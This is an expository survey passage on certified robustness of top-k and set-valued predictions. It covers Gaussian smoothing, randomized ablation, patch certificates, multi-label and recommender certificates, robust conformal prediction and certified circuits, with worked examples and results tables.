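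Certifying every label in the list from the same sample would require a lower and an upper bound for each label, or 2c bounds in total. For ImageNet, this would widen SimuEM's margins by only about 3%.

### How the sample size limits the radius

For a single label, 100,000 unanimous copies at α = 0.001 limit the radius to about 3.8σ. For lists, the BinoCP formula gives a limit of about 4.5σ for k = 3 and 4.8σ for k = 5. SimuEM's limit for k = 3 on ImageNet is slightly lower, at 4.3σ. Sampling ten times as many copies, for a million in total, would raise the top-1 limit only to 4.3σ even if all of them were unanimous.

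Lin and colleagues list several ways to reduce the computation needed for sampling, including adjusting the number of samples during certification and using more efficient confidence intervals. Their analytic method runs the network on the clean input, approximates how noise would spread its outputs, and draws samples from this approximation. The resulting bound applies to the label's probability under the approximation, while the standard bound is based on votes on real noisy copies of the input, so the two methods' certified accuracies are not directly comparable.

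### The measurements of 2020

Jia and colleagues tested their certificate on ImageNet and on CIFAR10, a benchmark of small photographs in 10 classes. They reused Cohen and colleagues' public base classifiers, a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet and a 110-layer ResNet for CIFAR10, both trained on noisy images to predict a single label. They set σ to 0.5 and α to 0.001, took 100,000 noisy copies of each image, and used SimuEM. An image counts towards certified top-k accuracy at a given attack size if its true label has a certified radius at least that large.

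Under attacks of length up to 0.5, the certified accuracies were:

| Benchmark | Top-1 | Top-2 | Top-3 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 45.2% | 58.8% | 67.2% | – |
| ImageNet | 46.6% | – | 57.8% | 62.8% |

Going from one label to three adds 22 percentage points of certified accuracy on CIFAR10 and 11 on ImageNet. The CIFAR10 gain means less, because three random labels would include the correct one 30% of the time. On ImageNet, five random labels would include it only 0.5% of the time, so almost all of the 16-point gain from top-1 to top-5 reflects information about the image.

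The benefit of a longer list also depends on the attack size. On CIFAR10, the gaps between the accuracies for different k shrink as the attack grows from zero. On ImageNet, they stay about the same.

A larger noise level σ lowers top-3 accuracy without an attack but increases robustness, as it does for a single label. The confidence level has little effect, so the curves for different levels almost overlap. For example, if l gets 40,000 of 100,000 votes, making α a hundred times smaller lowers BinoCP's p_l only from 39.5% to 39.3%.

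To allow for false certificates, Jia and colleagues adapt the correction from the single-label case. For m test images, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

true accuracy ≥ (measured accuracy − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)) / (1 − α)

With 500 images and ρ = 0.001, a measured accuracy of 62.8% would guarantee at least 61.8%.

A literature search in October 2026 found no newer figure for certified top-k accuracy under Gaussian noise against ℓ2-norm attacks. Later work on top-k certificates mostly concerns other attacks. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* includes the Gaussian certificate in an ImageNet comparison, but measures attacks by the number of changed pixels. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) certifies top-k predictions made by the votes of many submodels. *Scalable and Precise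 Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) addresses attacks that alter one patch of an image.

### Better base classifiers since 2020

Single-label certified accuracy has risen greatly since then, mainly because base classifiers have become more accurate on noisy inputs, and the certificate has hardly changed.

One approach, denoised smoothing, removes the noise before classifying. Introduced by Salman and colleagues in 2020, it puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier and treats the two together as the base classifier, so the proof still applies. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing Gaussian noise in many small steps, so they are already trained to handle noise at every level. The method finds the step whose noise level matches σ, rescales the noisy image to match that step, and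 uses the model to estimate the clean image in a single pass. Running all the remaining steps would be slower and would accumulate errors.

The denoising model never estimates the noise perfectly. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) show that the denoised image equals the clean image plus a multiple of the estimation error, so the classifier sees images unlike those it was trained on. They search for noise that makes this error especially likely to mislead the classifier, then train the classifier on the resulting images. The table gives ImageNet certified accuracy at four attack sizes, alongside the best 2019 result at each size.

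| Base classifier | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on noise (2019) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier unchanged (2022) | 62% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier fine-tuned (2022) | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The 2025 row is based on only 100 images, so its 74% has a standard error of about four points. Its six-point lead over the fine-tuned 2022 version is therefore uncertain. The improvement over 2019 is much too large to be due to chance, but part of it comes from bigger models. Hedayatnia and colleagues use a classifier with 87 million parameters and a denoiser with 552 million.

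On CIFAR10 they use the same ResNet-110 for each method, which separates the effect of training from that of model size. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 43% with plain noise training, 62.8% with their method, and 63.4% with SmoothAdv, a 2019 method that trains the base classifier on adversarial inputs made for the smoothed classifier. At radius 1.0, it is 22% with plain noise training, 46.6% with their method, and 39.6% with SmoothAdv.

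A single σ can't suit both small and large attacks, so *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) lets σ vary between inputs. One smoothed model picks σ and certifies that the choice stays the same within some radius. A second smoothed model then classifies the image with that σ, and the final radius is the smaller of the two models' certified radii. On ImageNet, the paper reports gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% over earlier methods at attack sizes of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. This should also work for top-k lists, because the top-k proof only requires the noise around the clean and attacked inputs to have the same σ.

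None of these papers reports top-k accuracy, but CERTIFY requires only vote counts, so it would run on any of their classifiers. Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 74% accuracy for a single label, which is already higher than the 62.8% that Jia and colleagues certified for the top five labels, and allowing a list of labels can only raise the 74%.

Top-k certificates may help most under heavy noise. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested several denoising methods on 250 ImageNet images at σ = 2.0. With the one-step method of Carlini and colleagues, the prediction was correct for 46.8% of images, but certified accuracy was only 26.8%, even at radius zero. Their own method gradually pulls the denoised image towards the original, and its best version raised certified accuracy to 32.0%. In many of the uncertified cases, the right label probably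 came first but without a provable majority of the votes, and a top-3 certificate would require only a little over a quarter.

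## Top-k predictions when an attacker changes a few pixels or a patch

The Gaussian certificate covers perturbations of limited overall length, which suits attacks that change many pixels slightly. An attacker may instead change only a few pixels to any values, or put a sticker on an object before someone photographs it. The natural measure of such an attack is the number of changed pixels, known as the ℓ0 norm. Certifying against it requires a different kind of noise, and most of the proof then consists of counting.

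### Randomized ablation

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hide pixels instead of adding noise to them. Their method keeps e randomly chosen pixels from an image with d pixels and blanks out the rest. The smoothed classifier takes a vote over many of these ablated images. An attack on a few pixels has no effect on an ablated image that keeps none of those pixels.

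The network must distinguish blank pixels from black ones, so Levine and Feizi store each grey value s as the pair (s, 1 − s), which always sums to 1, and a blank pixel as (0, 0). The same encoding gives colour images six channels instead of three. As with Gaussian noise, the base classifier is trained on images blanked and encoded in the same way.

Suppose an attacker changes r pixels. Write C(d, e) for the number of ways to choose e pixels out of d. Of these choices, C(d − r, e) avoid every changed pixel, so the probability that the kept set contains at least one changed pixel is

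Δ = 1 − C(d − r, e) / C(d, e)

With d = 1,000 and e = 50, Δ is 5% for one changed pixel, 23% for five and 40% for ten.

If the kept set avoids the changed pixels, the clean and attacked images give the same ablated image, so the base classifier returns the same label for both. Only kept sets that include a changed pixel can give a different label, and their total probability is Δ. So no label's probability can rise or fall by more than Δ. Levine and Feizi use this limit to derive two certificates for a single label. The first requires the lower bound on the top label's probability, minus Δ, to stay above one half. The second requires that same difference to stay above every other label's upper bound plus Δ. The second can certify more, but, like SimuEM, it needs wider bounds because the bounds for all labels must hold at once.

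On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, keeping 45 pixels gave an accuracy of about 97% and a median certified radius of 8 pixels. On ImageNet the median was 16. The noise that Lee and colleagues used, which replaces random pixel values with other random values, gave medians of only 4 on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet. These are probably lower because the base classifier can detect which pixels are blank but not which have been replaced. The smoothed MNIST classifier withstood actual attacks that changed up to 31 pixels in the median case, many more than the certified 8.

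### The condition for a list

*Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* extends randomized ablation to lists. The proof divides the ablated images into three regions:

| Region | Probability from the clean image | Probability from the attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a changed pixel, with its old value | Δ | 0 |
| Keeps no changed pixel | 1 − Δ | 1 − Δ |
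| Keeps a changed pixel, with its new value | 0 | Δ |

These are likelihood-ratio regions, and the only possible ratios are infinity, 1 and 0. In the worst case, the base classifier returns the label l throughout the first region, which disappears under attack, so l falls from p_l to p_l − Δ. A group of t rivals with joint probability Q_t keeps all of it in the middle region and gains the whole of the third, which brings it to Q_t + Δ. The averaging argument from the Gaussian proof then shows that l stays in the top k if

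p_l − Δ > the minimum, over t = 1, …, k, of (Q_t + Δ) / t

As before, Q_t is the sum of the t smallest upper bounds among the k strongest rivals. The certified radius is the largest r for which this condition holds.

The Gaussian equation needs binary search when t is 2 or more, but this one is easy to rearrange. For each t, it requires

Δ < (t · p_l − Q_t) / (t + 1)

The limit on Δ is the largest right-hand side over t, and the radius is the largest number of changed pixels that keeps Δ below this limit.

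The paper argues that the earlier top-1 proof doesn't extend easily to lists, because Levine and Feizi bound each label separately. But their argument about unchanged kept sets also applies to whether the base classifier returns any label in a group, and it gives the same bound, Q_t + Δ. The Neyman-Pearson lemma also identifies the worst base classifier, which helps prove that the bound is tight.

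### A worked example with 1,000 pixels

Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, of which the method keeps 50. Label l has probability 0.70, the next three most likely labels have 0.15, 0.08 and 0.04, and the other labels share the remaining 0.03. We assume for now that these probabilities are exact.

To keep l in first place, we need 0.70 − Δ > 0.15 + Δ, so Δ must be below 0.275. Six changed pixels give Δ = 0.265 and seven give 0.302, so the top-1 radius is 6 pixels.

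For the top three, each group of rivals gives its own limit:

| Rivals in the group | Joint probability | Δ must be below | Radius in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.330 | 7 |
| 0.04 and 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.427 | 10 |
| 0.04, 0.08 and 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.4575 | 11 |

The top-3 radius is therefore 11 pixels. With 11 pixels changed, Δ is 0.433, so l keeps at least 26.7%, while the three rivals average at most 23.4%. With 12 changed, Δ is 0.462, so l may fall to 23.8%, while the rivals' average may reach 24.4%.

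Bounding the weakest rival alone would certify only 7 pixels, so grouping matters much more here than in the earlier Gaussian example, where it added about 1%. Under ablation, each rival's separate bound rises by the full Δ, however small its probability, so three separate bounds would count the third region three times.

### Rounding, and one missing pixel

All the kept sets are equally likely, and the base classifier returns one fixed label for each, so every label probability is a whole multiple of 1/C(d, e). The proof can therefore round the lower bound on l's probability up to the next multiple and the rivals' upper bounds down.

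With ten pixels and one kept, for example, the probabilities are multiples of 0.1. A lower bound of 0.72 rounds up to 0.8, a rival's upper bound of 0.15 rounds down to 0.1, and the top-1 radius grows from 2 pixels to 3. The gain is negligible for images of realistic size, since even 1,000 pixels with 50 kept give about 10⁸⁵ sets of kept pixels. If there are few enough sets for rounding to matter, one can run the classifier on all of them and get the exact probabilities.

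For k = 1, the certificate is tight. For larger k, the paper proves only that the radius can't be enlarged by more than one pixel without assuming something about the base classifier. The proof again builds a worst-case classifier, which must divide the third region among the rival labels so that they end up with equal probabilities. With Gaussian noise, the intermediate value theorem guarantees that an exact division exists. Here the region consists of a finite number of equally likely images, and an exact division may require splitting one of them. A rival can therefore end up one image short, and the proof compensates by letting the attacker change one more pixel. Because the images are equally likely, the construction doesn't need the induction used for Gaussian noise.

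The missing pixel can matter only if l and the rivals' average are within one ablated image of each other. In the worked example, they are about half a percentage point apart at 12 changed pixels, so a worst-case classifier already exists for that attack and the radius of 11 is tight.

The theorem has the same two conditions as the Gaussian case, plus a third that requires enough unchanged pixels to remain that changing one more would affect at least one more kept set.

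### Accuracy with up to five changed pixels

The experiments in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* used 500 test images from each of CIFAR10 and ImageNet. Ablation kept 50 pixels on CIFAR10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. The rest of the set-up matched the Gaussian top-k experiments, with 100,000 copies per image and SimuEM for the bounds. For the methods that add noise, the paper tried five noise levels and reported the best result at each attack size. These are the certified accuracies on ImageNet:

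| Method | Prediction | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, converted | Top-1 | 22.6% | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Random replacement of values | Top-1 | 33.8% | 10.4% | 7.0% |
| Randomized ablation | Top-1 | 63.4% | 61.8% | 60.8% |
| Gaussian noise, converted | Top-3 | 32.6% | 16.0% | 9.0% |
| Randomized ablation | Top-3 | 74.0% | 71.2% | 69.2% |

When an attacker changes five pixels, ablation certifies that the true label stays in the top three for 69.2% of images, compared with 9.0% for the converted Gaussian certificate. On CIFAR10, the figures are 78.0% and 0.4%.

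For a single label, the new theorem adds almost nothing to the accuracy. Ablation with the older estimator, which assigns all the remaining votes to one competing label, reached 58.6% at five pixels on ImageNet. Replacing that estimator with SimuEM accounts for the whole increase to 60.8%.

Ablation loses little accuracy when an attacker changes five pixels instead of one, because the pixels kept in each ablated copy rarely include a changed one. A 224 by 224 ImageNet image has 50,176 pixels. If each copy keeps 1,000 of them, only 9.6% of copies contain any of the five changed pixels.

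Keeping more pixels makes the classifier more accurate on unattacked images, but its certified accuracy reaches zero at a smaller attack size. Even if every ablated copy gets the same label, the condition requires Δ below k/(k + 1), which is 1/2 for top-1 and 3/4 for top-3. On CIFAR10 with 50 of 1,024 pixels kept, this limits the certified radius to 13 pixels for top-1 and 27 for top-3. Keeping 100 pixels would roughly halve both limits.

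The same method works for inputs other than images. The paper also tested it on ModelNet40, a benchmark of 3D objects represented as sets of points, keeping 16 points per copy. With 50 modified points, the method certified 57.0% of the objects for top-1 and 77.5% for top-3.

### Why the converted certificate is weak

A Gaussian certificate can be converted into one against few-pixel attacks because changing a few pixels produces a perturbation with a limited ℓ2 norm. If each colour value runs from 0 to 1, changing one pixel alters three values by at most 1 each, so changing r pixels gives a perturbation with norm at most √(3r). For five pixels this bound is √15 ≈ 3.87, so any label with a larger Gaussian radius stays in the top k under every five-pixel attack.

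The proof is valid but requires much more than necessary. For a radius of 3.87, the classifier must also withstand attacks that shift every colour value in an ImageNet photograph by about 2.5 of its 255 levels. At σ = 1.0, the highest noise level in the comparison, the formula from the previous section gives a top-3 radius of 3.87 only if l gets roughly 99.9% of the votes. With ablation, 35% is always enough for five pixels, however the other labels split the rest.

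The table contains a zero because sampling with 100,000 copies limits the top-1 radius to about 3.8σ. At σ = 1.0, this is just below the 3.87 needed for five pixels, so even a unanimous vote could not certify them.

Ablation, for its part, cannot certify anything against an attack that changes every pixel slightly, because every ablated copy would then contain changed pixels.

### Dividing the pixels among many models

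Ablation needs up to 100,000 runs per image because there are too many possible sets of kept pixels to try them all. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) avoids sampling by dividing the pixels into fixed, non-overlapping groups and training a separate model on each group. A changed pixel can then affect only one model's vote. If the leading label has 60 votes and the runner-up has 29, an attacker who changes 15 pixels can switch at most 15 votes, so the leading label still wins by at least 45 to 44.

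This guarantee holds with certainty instead of with confidence 1 − α, and it also covers changes to the same pixels in the training data. On CIFAR10, the median certified radius was 13 pixels, compared with 10 for randomized ablation, and certification was up to 3,000 times faster across the datasets tested. The method also has a top-k version, but it can't make an existing classifier robust, because it requires training a new set of models that each see only some of the pixels.

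### Patches

A patch attack changes a block of adjacent pixels, as a sticker does. A certificate against a given number of changed pixels also covers patches of that size, but it must allow for the changed pixels being anywhere in the image. Levine and Feizi's *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) reports results for unmodified randomized ablation against patches of 5 by 5 pixels. On CIFAR10, the method certified 13.28% of images when it kept 25 pixels, and none when it kept 50 or more. When it keeps 50, at least one of the 25 changed pixels appears in about 72% of the ablated copies, so an attacker can change most of the votes.

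Defences against patches therefore keep pixels that are next to each other, commonly in a vertical strip. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, one 19-pixel-wide strip starts at each column, which gives 224 copies of the image, each showing one strip. The classifier can label every copy, so the certificate needs no sampling and holds with certainty. A 32 × 32 patch overlaps 32 + 18 = 50 of the strips, or 22%. Randomized ablation that keeps 1,000 pixels would almost always include at least one of the patch's 1,024 pixels.

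### Counting the votes an attacker controls

Two earlier defences, Clipped BagNet from 2020 and PatchGuard from 2021, can certify top-k predictions against patches. For each possible patch position, they count each label's clean votes, meaning its votes from copies the patch doesn't touch. The true label keeps at least its clean votes, while a rival label can get at most its own clean votes plus the votes of all the touched copies. If fewer than k rivals can match or exceed the true label's clean votes, the true label stays in the top k.

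This check compares the true label with one rival at a time and lets each rival receive the votes of all the copies the patch touches. With 1,000 labels, this in effect gives the attacker 999 times as many votes as the patch controls. Checking every possible division of the votes would be accurate, but there are too many divisions to try.

*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues) avoids both problems with a method called CostCert. It calculates the smallest number of extra votes that would push the true label out of the top k and compares this with the attack budget, the largest number of copies that any patch of the given size can touch. For each patch position, the procedure is:

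1. Discard the votes from the touched copies, and count the clean votes for every label.
2. Take the k rivals with the most clean votes. For each one that is behind the true label, count how many votes it needs to draw level.
3. Add these numbers to get the cost, and check that it is larger than the budget.

If the check succeeds at every position, no patch of that size can remove the true label from the list. Ties count against the true label, so the result doesn't depend on how the classifier breaks them.

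The paper illustrates this with 17 copies of a photograph of a panda, of which 9 vote for panda, 4 for dog and 4 for cat. A patch touches three copies that had voted for panda, which leaves 6 clean votes for panda, 4 for dog and 4 for cat. If each rival is compared with panda separately, either could rise to 7, so panda might come third. But raising both to 6 would take four votes, and the attacker controls only three. CostCert therefore certifies that panda stays in the top two. It cannot certify first place, because one rival needs only two votes to tie.

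CostCert's check is equivalent to the averaging condition for randomized ablation, with clean votes in place of the probabilities in the shared region and the attack budget in place of Δ. In the 1,000-pixel example, an attack on 11 pixels would have to add 53 percentage points to bring all three rivals level with l, but it controls only 43. An attack on 12 pixels would have to add 45 points and controls 46, so the certificate fails at the same size as before. CostCert has one advantage against patches, which is that it counts the votes each patch position actually removes, while the ablation certificate assumes that l loses as many as possible.

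### Results for patches

In the experiments, every method used the same base classifier, a vision transformer with 87 million parameters, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table gives certified accuracy for a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, which covers 2% of the image. The experiments included PatchGuard with and without its masking step, which discards some of the most suspicious votes.

| Method | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 |
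|---|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time comparison, no masking | 41.0% | 49.8% | 52.1% |
| PatchGuard with masking | 43.5% | 57.1% | 62.2% |
| CostCert | 41.0% | 59.4% | 66.4% |

The first and last rows agree for top-1 because a single competing label is enough to displace the correct one, so there is no group of competing labels to consider. Masking raises certified accuracy but lowers accuracy on images without a patch, from 87.7% to 85.1% for top-5.

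CostCert's lead over PatchGuard grows with the size of the patch. Against a patch 96 pixels wide, which covers 18% of the image, PatchGuard gave no useful certificates, while CostCert still certified between 29.9% and 57.3% of images, depending on the dataset and on whether the list had five or ten labels. A patch this wide touches 114 of the 224 strips. If all the strips originally voted for the true label, as they did for 2,365 of the ImageNet images, the true label keeps 110 clean votes. Comparing it with one rival at a time allows every rival to reach 114 votes, so this method can only guarantee a place in the top 1,000, which includes every label. CostCert guarantees second place or better, because bringing even two rivals level would take 220 votes and the attacker controls only 114.

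Zhou, Wang and colleagues wrote their own versions of the earlier top-k checks because no public code was available, so the comparison depends partly on the quality of those versions. CostCert's own check adds little computing time, taking 1,048 seconds for the full validation set once the network has labelled all the copies.

The guarantee assumes a single patch whose maximum size is known when the certificate is computed, and the experiments covered only square patches. With vertical strips, the number of touched copies depends only on the patch's width, so a certificate for a square also covers a taller patch of the same width. A wider patch needs a new check that allows for more touched copies. Two separate patches could touch twice as many strips, and the check would have to consider every pair of positions.

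Some newer defences mask parts of the image and certify more images than strip voting does when only the top prediction counts. But they require the model to predict the true label for every masked copy, so they do not extend to cases where the true label ranks only second or third.

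## Inputs with several correct labels, recommendation lists and prediction sets

The certificates so far apply to inputs with one correct label and guarantee that this label stays on the list. But a photograph of a dog on a sofa has two correct labels, and a film website recommends ten films at once. An attack may remove some of the right answers and leave others, so a certificate has to guarantee that at least a certain number remain.

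### Several correct labels

*MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) extends Gaussian smoothing to multi-label classifiers, which return a set of labels for each input. Its theorem gives a certified intersection size e, meaning that the k labels returned by the smoothed classifier include at least e of the true labels under any adversarial perturbation up to a given length.

The base classifier f now returns k′ labels for each noisy copy, so a label's probability becomes the probability that it is among those k′. These probabilities add up to k′ instead of 1, which breaks a step in the top-k proof. That proof treated the joint probability of a group S as the probability that f returns a label in S, but the two differ if f can return two labels from S on the same noisy copy.

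The repair is to look at the share of the k′ returned labels that belong to S. This share always lies between 0 and 1, and its average over the noise is Q/k′, where Q is the sum of the group's label probabilities. After an attack δ,

sum of the probabilities in S ≤ k′ · Φ(Φ⁻¹(Q/k′) + ‖δ‖/σ)

Jia, Qu and Gong prove this with a version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma that handles several functions at once. The result also follows from the bound that Cohen and colleagues mention for any function with values between 0 and 1.

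The rest of the proof counts places on the list. If fewer than e true labels are among the k, then at least k − e + 1 wrong labels are, and each of them ranks at least as high as the e-th strongest true label. It is therefore enough to show that the e-th strongest true label stays above the (k − e + 1)-th strongest wrong one. For the wrong labels, the proof uses the same averaging as before. For the true labels, it averages in the other direction, because the strongest label in a group can't be below the group's average. If u true labels have probabilities adding up to at least A, then after the attack

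strongest of the u labels ≥ (k′/u) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(A/k′) − ‖δ‖/σ)

Suppose σ = 0.5, k′ = 1 and k = 3. The true labels, "dog" and "sofa", each have probability 35%, and three wrong labels have 12%, 10% and 8%. Under an attack of length 0.3, the probability of "dog" could fall to 16.2%. The single-label top-3 certificate counts "sofa" as a rival of "dog" and can only limit the third-strongest rival to 21.6%, so it certifies neither true label. The combined probability of the two true labels stays at or above 47.0%, so at least one of them has 23.5% or more. The three wrong labels total at most 53.0%, so the weakest has at most 17.7%, and at least one true label therefore stays in the top three. This joint guarantee holds for attacks shorter than 0.39, while the single-label certificate covers each label only up to 0.24.

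Grouping helps only when the group has more than k′ members. With k′ = 2, f could return "dog" and "sofa" together on exactly the noisy copies that the attack makes rare, so both would lose votes at once. This fits the experiments, where a larger k′ gave better results without an attack but worse results as the attack grew.

The main test used 500 photographs from VOC 2007, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object, with the same σ, k′ and k as in the example and 1,000 noisy copies per image. Certified precision is the share of the three returned labels that are guaranteed to be correct, and certified recall is the share of the true labels that are guaranteed to be returned. For attacks of length up to 0.5, the averages were:

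| Certificate | Certified precision | Certified recall |
|---|---|---|
| Single-label top-k certificate, applied to each true label | 24.3% | 51.6% |
| MultiGuard without joint bounds | 23.6% | 48.8% |
| MultiGuard | 31.3% | 66.4% |

The precision figures look low partly because an image with one true label can score at most one third. MultiGuard improves on the certificate that Jia and colleagues published in 2020, which already groups rivals, only because it bounds labels jointly. Without the joint bounds, it does slightly worse.

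### Recommendation lists

A recommender system learns from its users' ratings, and anyone can register an account. This allows data poisoning attacks, in which fake users submit ratings designed to spoil other people's recommendations. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) certifies that at least r of the N items recommended to a user stay on the list when up to a given number of fake users join, whatever ratings they submit.

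PORE repeatedly draws s users at random, trains a separate recommender on only their ratings, and lets that recommender vote for N′ items for each user in the draw. Each user's final list contains the N items with the most votes for that user. A draw without fake users gives the same votes as before the attack, so the attacker can influence only the draws that include fake users.

MovieLens-100k, a benchmark of film ratings, has 943 users. Suppose PORE draws 200 of them at a time, each recommender votes for one film per user, and the final list has ten films. A given user is in about 21% of the draws. Suppose each film on this user's list gets a vote in 1.8% of all draws, and every other film in at most 0.1%. If one fake user joins, about 21% of draws will include it, so each listed film will still get a vote in at least 1.42% of draws. The attacker controls the real user's recommendations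 only in the 4.5% of draws that include both the real user and the fake one.

An attacker who gave all these votes to one unlisted film could raise it above all ten listed films. To replace more films, the attacker would have to divide the votes. Three unlisted films could average 1.57%, but four could average only 1.20%, which is below the 1.42% that each listed film keeps. At least seven of the ten listed films therefore stay. Bounding the unlisted films one at a time would allow each to reach 4.5%, so the certificate could not guarantee that any listed film stays.

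In experiments on a larger benchmark with about 10 million ratings, a certificate that bounds items separately could not guarantee any correct recommendations once a single fake user joined, while PORE still gave useful guarantees. PORE's voting also has little effect on accuracy. On MovieLens-100k without an attack, 33.3% of the ten recommended films were among those held back for testing, compared with 33.1% for a single recommender trained on all users. The main drawback is computation, because the standard setting trains 100,000 recommenders.

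PORE certifies membership but not order, so an attack within the limit could move the seven remaining films to the bottom of the list. It also doesn't rule out an attacker promoting a particular film, which would take only one of the three unprotected places. Jia, Liu and colleagues leave guarantees against such targeted attacks to future work.

### Search results

Search engines face a different attack, in which a web page's author replaces words with synonyms to move the page up the results. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) certifies that no document outside the top K can enter it this way. Its method, CertDR, makes many copies of each document and replaces every word in each copy with a random choice from a list of similar words. A ranking model scores each copy from 0 to 1 for relevance to the query,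 and CertDR ranks the documents by their average scores.

If an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, CertDR draws from the synonym's list, which mostly overlaps with the original word's list. With a 90% overlap, one swap can affect at most 10% of the copies, and ten swaps at most 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. An attack can raise a document's average score by no more than this share. The top K is therefore safe if the gap between the scores in places K and K + 1 is larger than the largest possible increase for any document outside the top K. Bounding the documents as a group would not help, because each has its own score and they do not share a fixed number of votes.

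This certificate also concerns membership in the top K. If the documents in the top K aren't edited, their scores stay the same, so their order can't change either. But their authors may edit them too, and Wu and colleagues, like the 2020 top-k paper, leave a guarantee about order to future work.

With BERT, a pre-trained language model, CertDR certified first place for 15.5% of 200 queries from a benchmark of web documents, the top ten for 3.0%, and the top 20 for none. When Wu and colleagues attacked the documents, 40.0% moved up in lists with a certified top ten, compared with 96.7% in an undefended system. The certificate allows this because a document can rise from place 60 to place 30 without entering the top ten. The 40.0% is a rough figure, since 3.0% of 200 queries is only six.

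### Prediction sets that vary in size

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, called the coverage, such as 90%. It scores each label by how badly it fits the input, uses held-out labelled examples to find a threshold that 90% of true labels score below, and returns every label that scores below it.

The guarantee assumes that new inputs resemble the held-out examples, and attacked inputs may not. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Gendler and colleagues showed in 2022 that attacks of limited ℓ2 norm break the coverage of the standard method. They proposed randomized smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP), which derives a label's score from its average over noisy copies of the input. As *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) explains,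 an attack can then raise the score by at most ‖δ‖/σ, so RSCP raises the threshold by the value of this bound for the largest attack it must withstand.

This is the same bound as in the Gaussian top-k proof, on the Φ⁻¹ scale. Suppose the average scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.90. To allow for attacks up to half as long as σ, the threshold must rise to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.90) + 0.5) ≈ 0.963. Every label in the clean input's ordinary set is then also in the attacked input's larger set, so coverage is still at least 90%. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) describes this containment as the argument behind almost all robust conformal methods based on smoothing.

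RSCP's proof holds for exact averages, but the method estimates them by sampling. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports that later work found the original guarantee invalid for this reason, and that a corrected version, RSCP+, often returns trivial sets, which contain every label. Such sets have perfect coverage but are uninformative, so researchers compare these methods by average set size. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* reduces the size by transforming the scores or by training the classifier to produce smaller sets. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* replaces smoothing with programs that analyse the neural network itself, so it can also cover other measures of attack size.

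Other methods keep the smoothing but change how they bound the scores. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) bounds the average score directly and treats the classifier as a black box. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) works with any kind of smoothing, including noise designed for sparse data such as graphs.

*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* needs only one noisy copy of each input. It bounds how far an attack can reduce the probability, over the random noise, that the prediction set contains the true label, and no longer requires the attacked input's set to contain the clean input's set. The probability is again the average of a function between 0 and 1, so the Gaussian bound applies. If the sets cover 96.3% of true labels on noisy copies of clean inputs, an attack of length σ/2 cannot reduce the coverage below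 90%. The guarantee holds only if the noise is unpredictable, since an attacker can push coverage below the guaranteed level when the noise is fixed in advance.

A top-k list always has k labels, so a stronger attack can only make its certificate fail, whereas a conformal set can grow to maintain its coverage, and a large set indicates that the answer is uncertain. A top-k certificate applies to one particular input, whether or not the certified label is correct. Conformal prediction guarantees that the set contains the correct label, but only on average over many inputs, so it may reach 90% coverage overall while consistently failing on one kind of photograph.

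### Certifying which parts of a network matter

Smoothing can also certify the result of an analysis. Researchers who study how neural networks work look for circuits, small parts of a network responsible for one behaviour, such as recognizing crocodiles. A discovery algorithm takes a set of example images and selects the neurons or connections that seem to matter for them. Changing a few examples can change the selection considerably, so the circuit may represent only those photographs and not crocodiles in general.

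Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, therefore randomize the set of examples and leave the images and the network unchanged. They delete each example with probability p, run the discovery algorithm on the remaining ones, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if the algorithm selects it with a probability above a threshold τ, and they exclude it if the algorithm leaves it out equally consistently. Otherwise, the method abstains, and the component stays out of the circuit. The certificate covers up to r edits to the example set, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

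r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

The formula comes from a counting argument like the one for randomized ablation. With probability pʳ, the deletions remove all r edited examples, and the edits then have no effect. A component's selection probability can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ, and the majority decision stays the same as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least one half. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, one edit can lower the probability from 95% to 55%, but two could lower it to 31%, so the certificate covers only one edit.

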